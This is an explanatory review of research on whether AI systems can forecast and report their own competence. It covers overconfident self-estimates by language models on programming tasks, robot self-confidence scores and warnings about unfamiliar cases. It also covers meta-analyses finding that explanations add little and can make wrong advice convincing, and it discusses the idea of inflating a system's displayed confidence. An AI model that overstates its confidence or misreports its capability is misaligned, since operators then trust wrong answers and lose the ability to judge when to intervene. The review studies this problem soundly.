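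In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying any of them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model had an even chance of succeeding at each task, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, but its estimates were good enough for it to profit from turning down the less promising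 ones. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so it was their optimistic estimates that reduced their earnings.

Success on longer tasks is harder to forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or after seeing the finished solution.

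| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, although the model had less information. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. One case suggests how a finished solution can mislead. Before working on a change to a web browser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

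Estimates made during the work were not much better. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was similar whether the task succeeded or failed. An operator who stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have lost many good solutions. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on other multi-step tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The two results are hard to compare because the Sonnet models estimated their own chances while working, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model make the estimates.

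Telling the second copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the share of failed tasks with an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike, which the operator could have done by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

These models could therefore only weakly predict their success on such tasks before they started, and Gemini 3 Pro, whose advance estimates averaged 99%, could hardly do so at all. Newer models may do better. Barkan and colleagues found that successive Claude models got better at this on short tasks, but they found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

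### What readers take from the wording

A model's confidence helps readers only if the model conveys it to them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old models by now. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

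The first 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the readers did:

| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The ordinary explanations evidently conveyed little of the information the models had. Readers of the GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 explanations also tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

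For the other 179 participants, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their internal confidence. They also varied the length of the replies, from about nine words giving only the answer and the expression of confidence to long explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies).

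Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Developers could have software choose the wording based on the model's internal probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence in words would be simpler, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which this was less accurate.

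The better wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Someone who learns that an answer about inorganic chemistry is doubtful still needs a way to find the right one.

### Why training coverage is so hard to state

Engineers can list the conditions in which a delivery robot will work and count the gaps in its training. They can't make such a list for a language model, because people may use the same model for tasks as different as drafting a lease and debugging a database. Its training data may contain trillions of words, and many developers don't publish that data, so outsiders can't calculate how far a request is from the nearest training examples, as they could with the robot's images.

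Asking a language model what its training covered doesn't reliably reveal the answer. Suppose an accountant asks whether its training included the tax rules for Danish fish farms. The model can't look through its training data, because training adjusted its weights without storing a list of the texts used. It may answer "yes" because its training included many texts about Danish taxes, or because helpful assistants usually say yes. A fluent answer to a test question wouldn't show that training covered the fish farm rules, since the model could be applying the rules for ordinary farms.

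Developers publish some information in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model and resemble the model cards for smaller systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of the model's capabilities, safeguards and honesty, and lists financial analysis among its strengths. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains over the previous model in programming, computer use and long office tasks. The accountant can learn from these results that the newer model is probably better at office work in general. But a model that does well on average in financial analysis could still do poorly on fish farms, just as the robot did poorly at night despite scoring 96.1% overall.

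The European Union's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This can help publishers find out whether a company is likely to have used their books. But even an accurate list of sources wouldn't answer the accountant's main question. The list might include a government website when the training data contain only an old version of the relevant page, and the model may have learned little from a page that appeared in the data only once.

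The accountant can learn more by testing the model on 50 past cases with known answers. If it gets 46 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar cases is about 81% to 98%. The test won't reveal what was in the training data, and the accountant will have to repeat it when the developer replaces the model or the tax rules change.

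## Do people decide better when a system reports its limits?

The accountant had to test a language model on 50 past cases to learn how far to trust it. Some robots can report their own competence before each trip, and researchers have tested whether people who read these reports make better choices about when to let the robot drive. Other researchers have tried warning people when a case is unlike the training data, or teaching them in advance where a system fails.

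### How a robot forecasts its own success

Much of the work on robots comes from a group around the University of Colorado Boulder. Israelsen and colleagues describe its method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Before setting out, the robot simulates the trip many times and adds up its reward in each run. The software then compares these totals with the operator's standard, such as a minimum score. The average reward would not be enough, because a robot that always does fairly well can have the same average as one that usually does very well but sometimes falls into a hole.

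One way to make the comparison is to divide the points by which the good runs exceed the standard by the points by which the bad runs miss it:

C = Σ max(zᵢ − z\*, 0) / Σ max(z\* − zᵢ, 0),

where zᵢ is the total reward in run i and z\* is the standard. If C is above 1, the surpluses outweigh the shortfalls.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 for driving into a crater. In 80 of 100 simulated runs, it reaches the goal in 30 steps and scores 70. In the other 20, it hits a crater after 10 steps and scores −110. If the operator's standard is 0 points, C is (80 × 70) / (20 × 110), or about 2.5. If the standard is 60 points, C is (80 × 10) / (20 × 170), or about 0.24, and the same robot is a poor choice for this operator.

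In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) converted such a ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 and divided the scale into five labeled ranges, from "very bad" to "very good". An operator might read that the green robot has "good confidence in navigating to the goal".

These labels are easy to misread. The researchers define "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. But the robot in the example loses more in a crater than it gains from a successful run, so with a standard of 0, its surpluses and shortfalls balance when 61% of its runs succeed. With a standard of 60, the ratio is unfavourable even though 80% of the runs meet the standard.

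The forecast also doesn't show why a trip looks bad. Every route may be dangerous, or the planning software may have had too little time to find a good one. Israelsen and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which compares the plan's results with those expected from a trusted planner. An operator could respond to a poor plan by giving the robot more time to plan, but that wouldn't help on a map full of craters. The researchers also propose measures of how well the robot's model matches the world, how well its goals match the operator's, and how it has done in the past, but these are harder to calculate.

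All the simulated runs use the robot's own model of the world. If the model has no glass doors, the robot will never hit one in simulation, and its forecast will be too optimistic for an office full of them. To check forecasts against real results, Israelsen and colleagues suggest the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast chance of success on trip i and oᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A robot that always forecasts 80% gets a score of 0.16 if it succeeds on 80% of its trips and 0.34 if it succeeds on half of them. Lower is better, but the score measures only the forecasts. A robot that always fails and always forecasts failure gets a perfect 0.

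### Updating the forecast on the way

In the delivery simulation where obstacles moved after ten steps, Conlon and colleagues used a "surprise index" to decide when the robot should recalculate its forecast. The robot stored its predictions of what it would observe at each step. When it made an observation, the software added up the predicted probabilities of all the less likely observations. If the sum was below 0.05, the robot reran its simulations from its current position and issued a new report.

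For example, suppose the robot's forecast gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters, 30% of seeing one, 7% of seeing two and 3% of seeing three. If it sees one, the index is 0.07 + 0.03, or 0.10, and it keeps its forecast. If it sees two, the index is 0.03 and it recalculates. A robot that had forecast many craters would also recalculate if it saw none. In a second simulation, the researchers added obstacles and later removed them in half of the runs. In the other half, they removed obstacles and later added new ones. The robot's confidence followed the changes in difficulty.

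A surprise doesn't always mean anything has changed. Even if the forecast in the example is exactly right, the robot will see two or three craters in 10% of its steps, so on a 50-step trip it will recalculate about five times for no reason. If nobody is watching, this wastes only computing time, but an operator who receives five unnecessary messages per trip may stop reading them. The robot also has to monitor the right things. This one counted only craters and patches of dust, so a slipping wheel wouldn't have triggered a new forecast.

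### What operators did with the forecasts

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested the five labels on 155 people, recruited online, who had to get a simulated robot across a grid. The map showed only obstacles near the robot or ones it had already passed. Participants could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself at any time, or they could abort the task. Debris could throw the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task.

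Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 if the task failed, 3 if they aborted it, and 0.1 for every manual step. Aborting left 2 points for certain, so someone who let the robot do all the driving could expect more points from aborting if the robot's chance of success was below 40%.

Every participant did some tasks with a report and some without. One group got reports from the simulations, while another got reports with labels that the software picked at random. Some robots followed their driving policy, while others chose a random action half of the time. Participants didn't know which kind of robot or report they had.

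Tasks with reports from the simulations ended in failure significantly less often than tasks without reports. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. But their reported test statistic and number of tasks imply a value of about 0.15, which is usually considered small. Their test also assumes the tasks are independent, although the same people did several, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

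People aborted tasks more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been trips they cut short. Cutting a trip short helps if the robot would have been lost, but not if it would have arrived. The researchers give results for failures and aborted tasks but not for bonus points, so it is unclear how much better off the participants were overall.

The reports clearly influenced who drove. The researchers measured this with

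control = (a_robot − a_person) / (a_robot + a_person),

where each a is a number of steps. If the robot drove 24 steps and the person 6, the result is 0.6. People drove significantly more themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". But they tended to follow the label regardless of its accuracy. A few short trips evidently didn't teach them to ignore random reports, so a robot with a faulty forecast could have led them to take over on easy trips and sit back on dangerous ones.

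The reports barely changed how much people said they trusted the robot. People rated its capability and reliability slightly higher with reports from the simulations than without any, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Good driving raised both ratings substantially. So people could use a report to decide when to take over without changing their general opinion of the robot, which is probably what a developer should want.

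Israelsen and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which 255 online participants supervised a robot that had to deliver doughnuts while avoiding a pursuer. Participants saw a map and approved or cancelled each trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if they approved a trip that ended in capture, and lost a little if they cancelled. Some participants saw only the forecast, some saw only the measure of planning quality, some saw both, and some saw neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. Israelsen and colleagues don't give the size of the improvement, but they mention similar findings from a later experiment with a physical robot.

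### Do people notice unfamiliar cases by themselves?

Operators might not need a warning if they could see for themselves when a case was unlike the system's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 online participants in each of three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would commit a new offence within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

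The researchers trained the software for the first two tasks only on older defendants (from 25 or 26 years) and the software for the third only on longer biographies. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, and no group received a warning. People working alone and the software working alone had these accuracies:

| Task | People, familiar | Software, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Software, unfamiliar |
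|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| New offence | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people helped by the software did worse than the software alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but people with help never did significantly better than the software alone.

In the task on release terms, people agreed with the software about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people recognised when its predictions were more likely to be wrong. But agreement also fell in the group that never saw a prediction, so at least part of the drop must have another cause. People's own judgement of young defendants may have differed more from the software's. In the task on new offences, agreement did not fall significantly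 in two of the three groups that saw predictions during the test. In the profession task, people agreed with the software slightly more often on the unfamiliar, shorter biographies, perhaps because these gave them less information.

When a system doesn't report its limits, people have few other clues about when to trust it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who rarely learn whether a model was right judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. An operator who does this could come to trust a robot on clear streets, where both do well, and then keep trusting it in fog, where it may do worse.

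Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations. Participants could change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. They were no more accurate than participants given fixed explanations, and they still followed wrong predictions. But in the two tasks about defendants, more people found the help useful when it was interactive. In the task on new offences, people with interactive explanations were also more likely to name race and sex among the main influences on their own predictions.

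### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust a program's numerical predictions. People should make larger corrections when a case is unlike the training data, because the program is more likely to be wrong there. Participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases corrected the two kinds too similarly. On average, their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

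In a second experiment, warning people when a case had values that were unusual in the training data reduced their distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. Marking familiar cases with an "endorsement" reduced it by 28%, and using both messages reduced it by 49%. If the gap from the first experiment held here, people who saw both messages would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. A third experiment suggested that the messages also work when cases lie only slightly outside the training range.

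This is good evidence that people can use a simple label that marks cases as unfamiliar. Software can label numbers in a table by comparing each value with the training range, but a robot's camera images are harder to label reliably.

In an online study in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), each health prediction came with a score that was low if the input looked unlike the training data. People trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. The scores were intended to have this effect, but wrong scores might have had the same effect, just as people followed the robots' random reports.

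### Teaching people where a system fails

Warnings require software that detects the difficult cases. Developers could instead teach people in advance which cases to handle themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag had people work through nine examples chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. For each one, participants either answered or left the answer to the system, then saw the correct answer and the system's. Next they saw two similar examples and words typical of that type of question, such as "genus", "shrubs" and "species". They then wrote a sentence describing the type, to use later when deciding whether to rely on the system.

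Learning where a system is weak can help people, but they have to identify the weak area correctly. Suppose a system answers 40% of questions about plants correctly and 90% of all others, and half of the questions are about plants. A person who gets 70% of both kinds right will score 70% alone and 65% by always following the system. If they answer the plant questions themselves and leave the rest to the system, they will score 80%. If they conclude that the system is bad at science in general and also answer half of the other questions themselves, they will score 75%. When learners write down the lesson they have drawn, a teacher can see what they have concluded.

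Developers could also tell people directly where a system tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong propose showing people how a system performs on particular groups of cases. For example, a delivery robot's operator might read that the robot fails to detect one in three glass doors. The operator then doesn't have to discover the pattern, though someone who has watched the robot hit a door may remember the fault better.

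Either approach can teach people only about failures that developers have found. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that people often have to use a system's advice on data from unknown distributions. An operator who has learned to watch for glass doors may even feel too safe around a hazard the developers missed, such as thin ice.

### A true warning needs a better alternative

A warning can be accurate and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, flags 100 of them as doubtful and gets 60 of the flagged ones right. If the operator takes over all 100 flagged cases, the change in the number of correct decisions is

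change = n × (h − s),

where n is the number of flagged cases, h is the operator's accuracy on them and s is the system's. An operator who is right 75% of the time gets 75 of the flagged cases right, a gain of 15. One who is right 50% of the time gets only 50 right, a loss of 10. The second operator should keep following the system, although the warning is true and 40 of its answers are wrong.

An operator's general accuracy doesn't reliably indicate h, because a case that is hard for the system may also be hard for a person. If a perfect detector had flagged every unfamiliar case in the study by Liu and colleagues, and people had then decided those cases without the software, the accuracies in the table suggest that they would have gained 0.9 percentage points on release terms, lost 1.6 on new offences and lost 8.2 on professions. The software did worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks,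 but people were hardly better than the software at the first task and worse at the other two. Similarly, most readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

A warning can still help an operator who can't beat the system, because the operator may be able to wait, ask a specialist or do nothing. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 5. Acting on a flagged case with a 60% chance of being right then loses 1.4 points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5), while leaving it alone loses nothing. The operator who is right only half of the time should therefore stop at every flagged case. The robot operators had this kind of choice because they could press a button to abort a trip.

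### False alarms and ignored warnings

The calculation also shows why an operator may be right to ignore a detector that works fairly well. The detector in the earlier example flagged 65 of 1,000 images, 16 of them unfamiliar and 49 of them false alarms. Suppose the system is right on 60% of the unfamiliar images and 95% of the familiar ones, and a person is right on 75% of both. If the person takes over every flagged image, they gain 2.4 correct answers on the unfamiliar images (16 × 0.15) but lose 9.8 on the false alarms (49 × 0.20). Taking over every flagged image improves accuracy only if at least 57% of those images are unfamiliar.

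A person could also look at the flagged image before deciding whether to overrule the system, and would recognise some false alarms, but looking takes time. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) studies this problem mathematically, using a model in which a decision maker can review a case before deciding, but starting a review has a fixed cost. The best advice then focuses on whether a review is worthwhile, even if this means giving the same message for cases in which the system favours opposite decisions. For an operator, "check this one" could be more useful than a choice between 62% and 58%. The result is theoretical and assumes that the system's internal scores are well calibrated.

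People also follow correct warnings only partly. In the 2022 robot study, they sometimes let the robot drive itself after a "bad" or "very bad" report, though much less often than after a good one. Some may have done so because manual steps lost them bonus points. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, people with both messages still made predictions that were about half as far from the best one as those of people without them.

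If people make too little use of a system's good advice, a developer might be tempted to exaggerate the system's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou) found signs that people can do better when a system appears more confident than it is, even if its original confidence is accurate. This is a real objection to the view that the most accurate report is always the most helpful. But exaggeration is risky for an operator who has to choose between robots or decide when to stop one. If a robot's chance of success is 70% and the system reports 90%, the operator could send it on a trip they would otherwise have cancelled. Operators who discovered the exaggeration might also discount later reports, including accurate ones.

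A better way to reduce false alarms is to warn people only when a change harms the system's performance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a method that compares the system's recent errors with its earlier ones and raises an alarm when the evidence shows that performance has become significantly worse. A robot on an empty beach would cause no alarm as long as it kept avoiding obstacles, even if the sand was unfamiliar. But the method needs the correct answers, at least after a delay. The delay is only minutes when a delivery company checks whether a robot has arrived, but it may be months before a hospital finds out whether a diagnosis was right, and doctors would be using the system's advice in the meantime.

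## Do explanations improve decisions, and when do they mislead?

An operator who gets a warning knows that a case may be difficult. An explanation adds reasons for the system's answer, but the operator still has to judge whether those reasons are good. To test whether explanations improve decisions, experimenters need three groups: people who decide alone, people who see only the system's advice, and people who see the same advice with an explanation.

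Suppose three groups of operators look at photographs of 100 flooded streets and decide whether a robot could get through each one. The system is right about 80 of the streets.

| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 62 |
| With advice | 68 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74 |
| With advice and explanation | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |

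People who saw the system's advice with explanations made 12 more correct decisions than people working alone, but people who saw the advice without explanations did just as well. Without that third group, the experimenters might have credited the explanations with the whole gain. Explanations led people to follow more of the right advice but also more of the wrong advice, which left the total unchanged. Both groups that received advice would have done better to follow it every time, which would have given them 80 correct decisions.

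Results from real experiments vary. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list average scores for several experiments with all three groups:

| Task | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the fat content of a meal | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
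| Identifying dog breeds | 68.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Predicting a new offence | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |
| Recognising toxic comments | 54.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% |

For the dog breeds, the "explanation" was only a rating of how certain the system was. The scores for income and new offences come from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), which had 50 people in each group. Its explanations were rules. One might be that the program predicts a new offence for anyone with more than three earlier arrests, whatever else is true of them. The researchers concluded that the predictions tended to help people but the rules added no specific benefit.

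### What the meta-analyses found

To combine experiments with different tasks, a meta-analysis converts each result to an effect size:

g ≈ (m₁ − m₂) / s,

where m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of two groups and s is the standard deviation of individual scores within them. In the meal experiment, the groups with and without explanations were 6 points apart and s was about 12, so g was about 0.5. The analysis then averages the effect sizes, giving each one the weight 1 / (v + τ²). Here v is the statistical uncertainty of that result, which is smaller for larger groups, and τ² is the variation in the true effect between experiments.

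By February 2022, Schemmer and colleagues had found nine suitable articles. In 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants, people given advice and explanations did better than people working alone, with an average effect of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). But only 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Their average effect was 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), so explanations could have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm. For a new experiment, the researchers expected a true effect anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

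*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles and estimated the added effect of explanations more precisely. People with advice and explanations again did better than people working alone, by 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76), in comparisons with about 4,589 participants. They did better than people with only the advice by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), in 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 0.09 difference is 0.9 points, or nine more correct decisions in 1,000.

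Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also estimated 0.09 from 14 papers, but that estimate's interval included zero. The 2026 estimate doesn't depend on a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results varied barely more than they would by chance.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated the risk of bias in each of 33 studies, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants after the experiment. The added effect of explanations was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in high-risk studies. Only four studies were high-risk, but the trend is what we would see if weaker methods inflated the results. Without those four, the average effect fell to 0.07 and could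 be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Such a gain also does not show that people became better at judging the advice. If a system answers 75 of 100 two-option questions correctly, people can gain the same 0.9 points by accepting its answers 1.8 percentage points more often, regardless of whether the answers are right.

### Teams that do worse than the system alone

A person using a system may do worse than the system would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to compare human-AI teams with people alone, and with whichever did better alone, the person or the system. The teams beat people alone by an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the system gave explanations had no significant effect on either result. The researchers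 suggest that future work focus less on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide the work between people and systems.

In one example from Vaccaro and colleagues, a system that detected fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw the system's answers were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the system alone. In a bird identification task with the same procedure, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people who saw its answers reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the system.

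The hotel teams had plenty of room to do better. If people's mistakes were independent of the system's, at least one of the two would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came close to this limit, but the hotel teams were less accurate than the system alone. Explanations could help people like them choose between their own answer and the system's, but on average they evidently haven't.

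*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI such as language models, found that the gap persists with newer systems. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for this meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.61). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

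In *AutoAnalysis*, people also improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. The experiments with explanations may also have had better systems or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

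Most of this evidence comes from people who judged separate cases one at a time, such as a review or a defendant. Schemmer and colleagues included only classification tasks, as did Haag, and about 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues came from choices among fixed options. *Explain To Decide* (2023) mentions a survey of the field that left out sequential decisions and games. Haag also excluded experiments in which people got an explanation only after a task, to use in the next one.

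An operator who studies a robot's strategy before a week of deliveries can use what they learn on every trip. This could make the benefit larger than 0.09, but an operator who misunderstands the strategy could also repeat the same mistake all week. The meta-analyses can't show which outcome is more likely.

### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

If a system is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often tends to raise their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that explanations had improved decisions only in studies where the system alone did better than both people working alone and people working with it. They therefore tested a system that was about as accurate as their participants.

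Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer with a confidence rating. Others got explanations, such as highlighted words that had influenced the answer or reasons supplied by human experts. Schemmer and colleagues list these scores, with about 100 people in each group that had help:

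| Task | Alone | Advice with confidence rating | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82.0% | 89.0% | 87.5% to 89.5% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91.0% to 92.0% |
| Law school test | 58.0% | 69.5% | 68.0% to 70.0% |

People working with the system outperformed both people alone and the system alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The results cover several kinds of explanation, including reasons for the two most likely answers instead of one. Seeing both might have encouraged people to weigh the alternatives, but the groups shown both did no better than the others.

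This danger is greatest when a system gets worse. If mud on the camera reduced the system in the flooded-street example to 50 correct answers out of 100, and people followed its advice as before, those who saw only the advice would make about 58 correct decisions. Those who also saw explanations would make 50, compared with 62 for people who worked alone.

Explanations written by language models may have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on a system more when they saw an explanation, but their accuracy hardly changed. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. People still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. The researchers did this analysis after the main one, so it needs confirmation. The most persuasive explanations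 also made people much slower, so an operator could lose time without deciding any better.

Schemmer and colleagues also describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants chose insulin doses for people with diabetes. Those who saw rules or similar cases as explanations followed the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, significantly more often than those who saw only the advice. Their average scores were also higher, at 70% and 73% compared with 65%, but the difference was not significant and each group had only about 15 people.

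An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence that would reveal a mistake. In their study of toxic comments, Carton and colleagues highlighted the words or passages that had influenced the system. People then marked fewer harmless comments as toxic but missed more of the toxic ones. The researchers suspect that people concentrated on the highlighted text and read the rest less carefully. They could therefore miss a politely worded threat, because it contains no insult for the system to highlight. The overall score hardly changed, so a moderator could not detect this risk from it.

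In these experiments, the explanations could be faithful to the system even when its answer was wrong, but an explanation can also be wrong itself. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in a text. When the picture and the text were both wrong, they reinforced each other, which the researchers call "double misdirection". People were more likely to question the system's decision when the picture and the text conflicted. Developers who edit all explanations to agree might therefore remove one of the few signs that something is wrong.

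People do not always over-rely on a system. Alufaisan and colleagues' participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and showing them the rules did not change this. In the dog breed experiment, people who saw the system's certainty followed its advice less often than those who didn't. *AI Knows Best?* also cites evidence that causal explanations can help people notice when a system is unreliable, and that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct. Many of the experiments recruited participants online. Trained operators might do better, but they might also have less time for each case.

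### When checking is easier than doing the task

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too long. If an operator counts all costs in minutes, a check is worthwhile when

e × d × L > k,

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the share of errors the check would catch, L is the time lost through an undetected error, and k is the time needed for the check.

Suppose the manager of a delivery company asks a language model whether a 40-page lease allows robots in the lobby. The model is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake wastes an hour, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking therefore saves 4.8 minutes on average, but reading the lease takes 20, so it makes sense for the manager to accept the answer unchecked. If the model points to the clause that allows robots, the manager can read it in two minutes, and the check becomes worthwhile.

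The manager needs to know what the lease allows before deciding whether to send a robot into the lobby, and the model's reasons matter only as far as they help with this. A reference to a clause helps because the clause is evidence about the lease itself. A list of the words that most influenced the model may be more faithful to the model, but it wouldn't help, because the manager would still have to read the lease.

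A quick check can also miss mistakes. The clause on page 12 may be genuine while another on page 30 overrides it. If reading only the first clause catches 20% of mistakes instead of 80%, the check saves 1.2 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes. Worse, seeing a real clause might make the manager feel sure of the answer.

The meal experiment fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) gave some people examples of similar meals and others a rule. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the examples helped people identify the system's mistakes better than the rule did. This makes sense if people could compare the meal with the examples and see whether the system's answer was plausible. Similar examples would be less useful for predicting new offences, because two defendants with the same record may behave differently.

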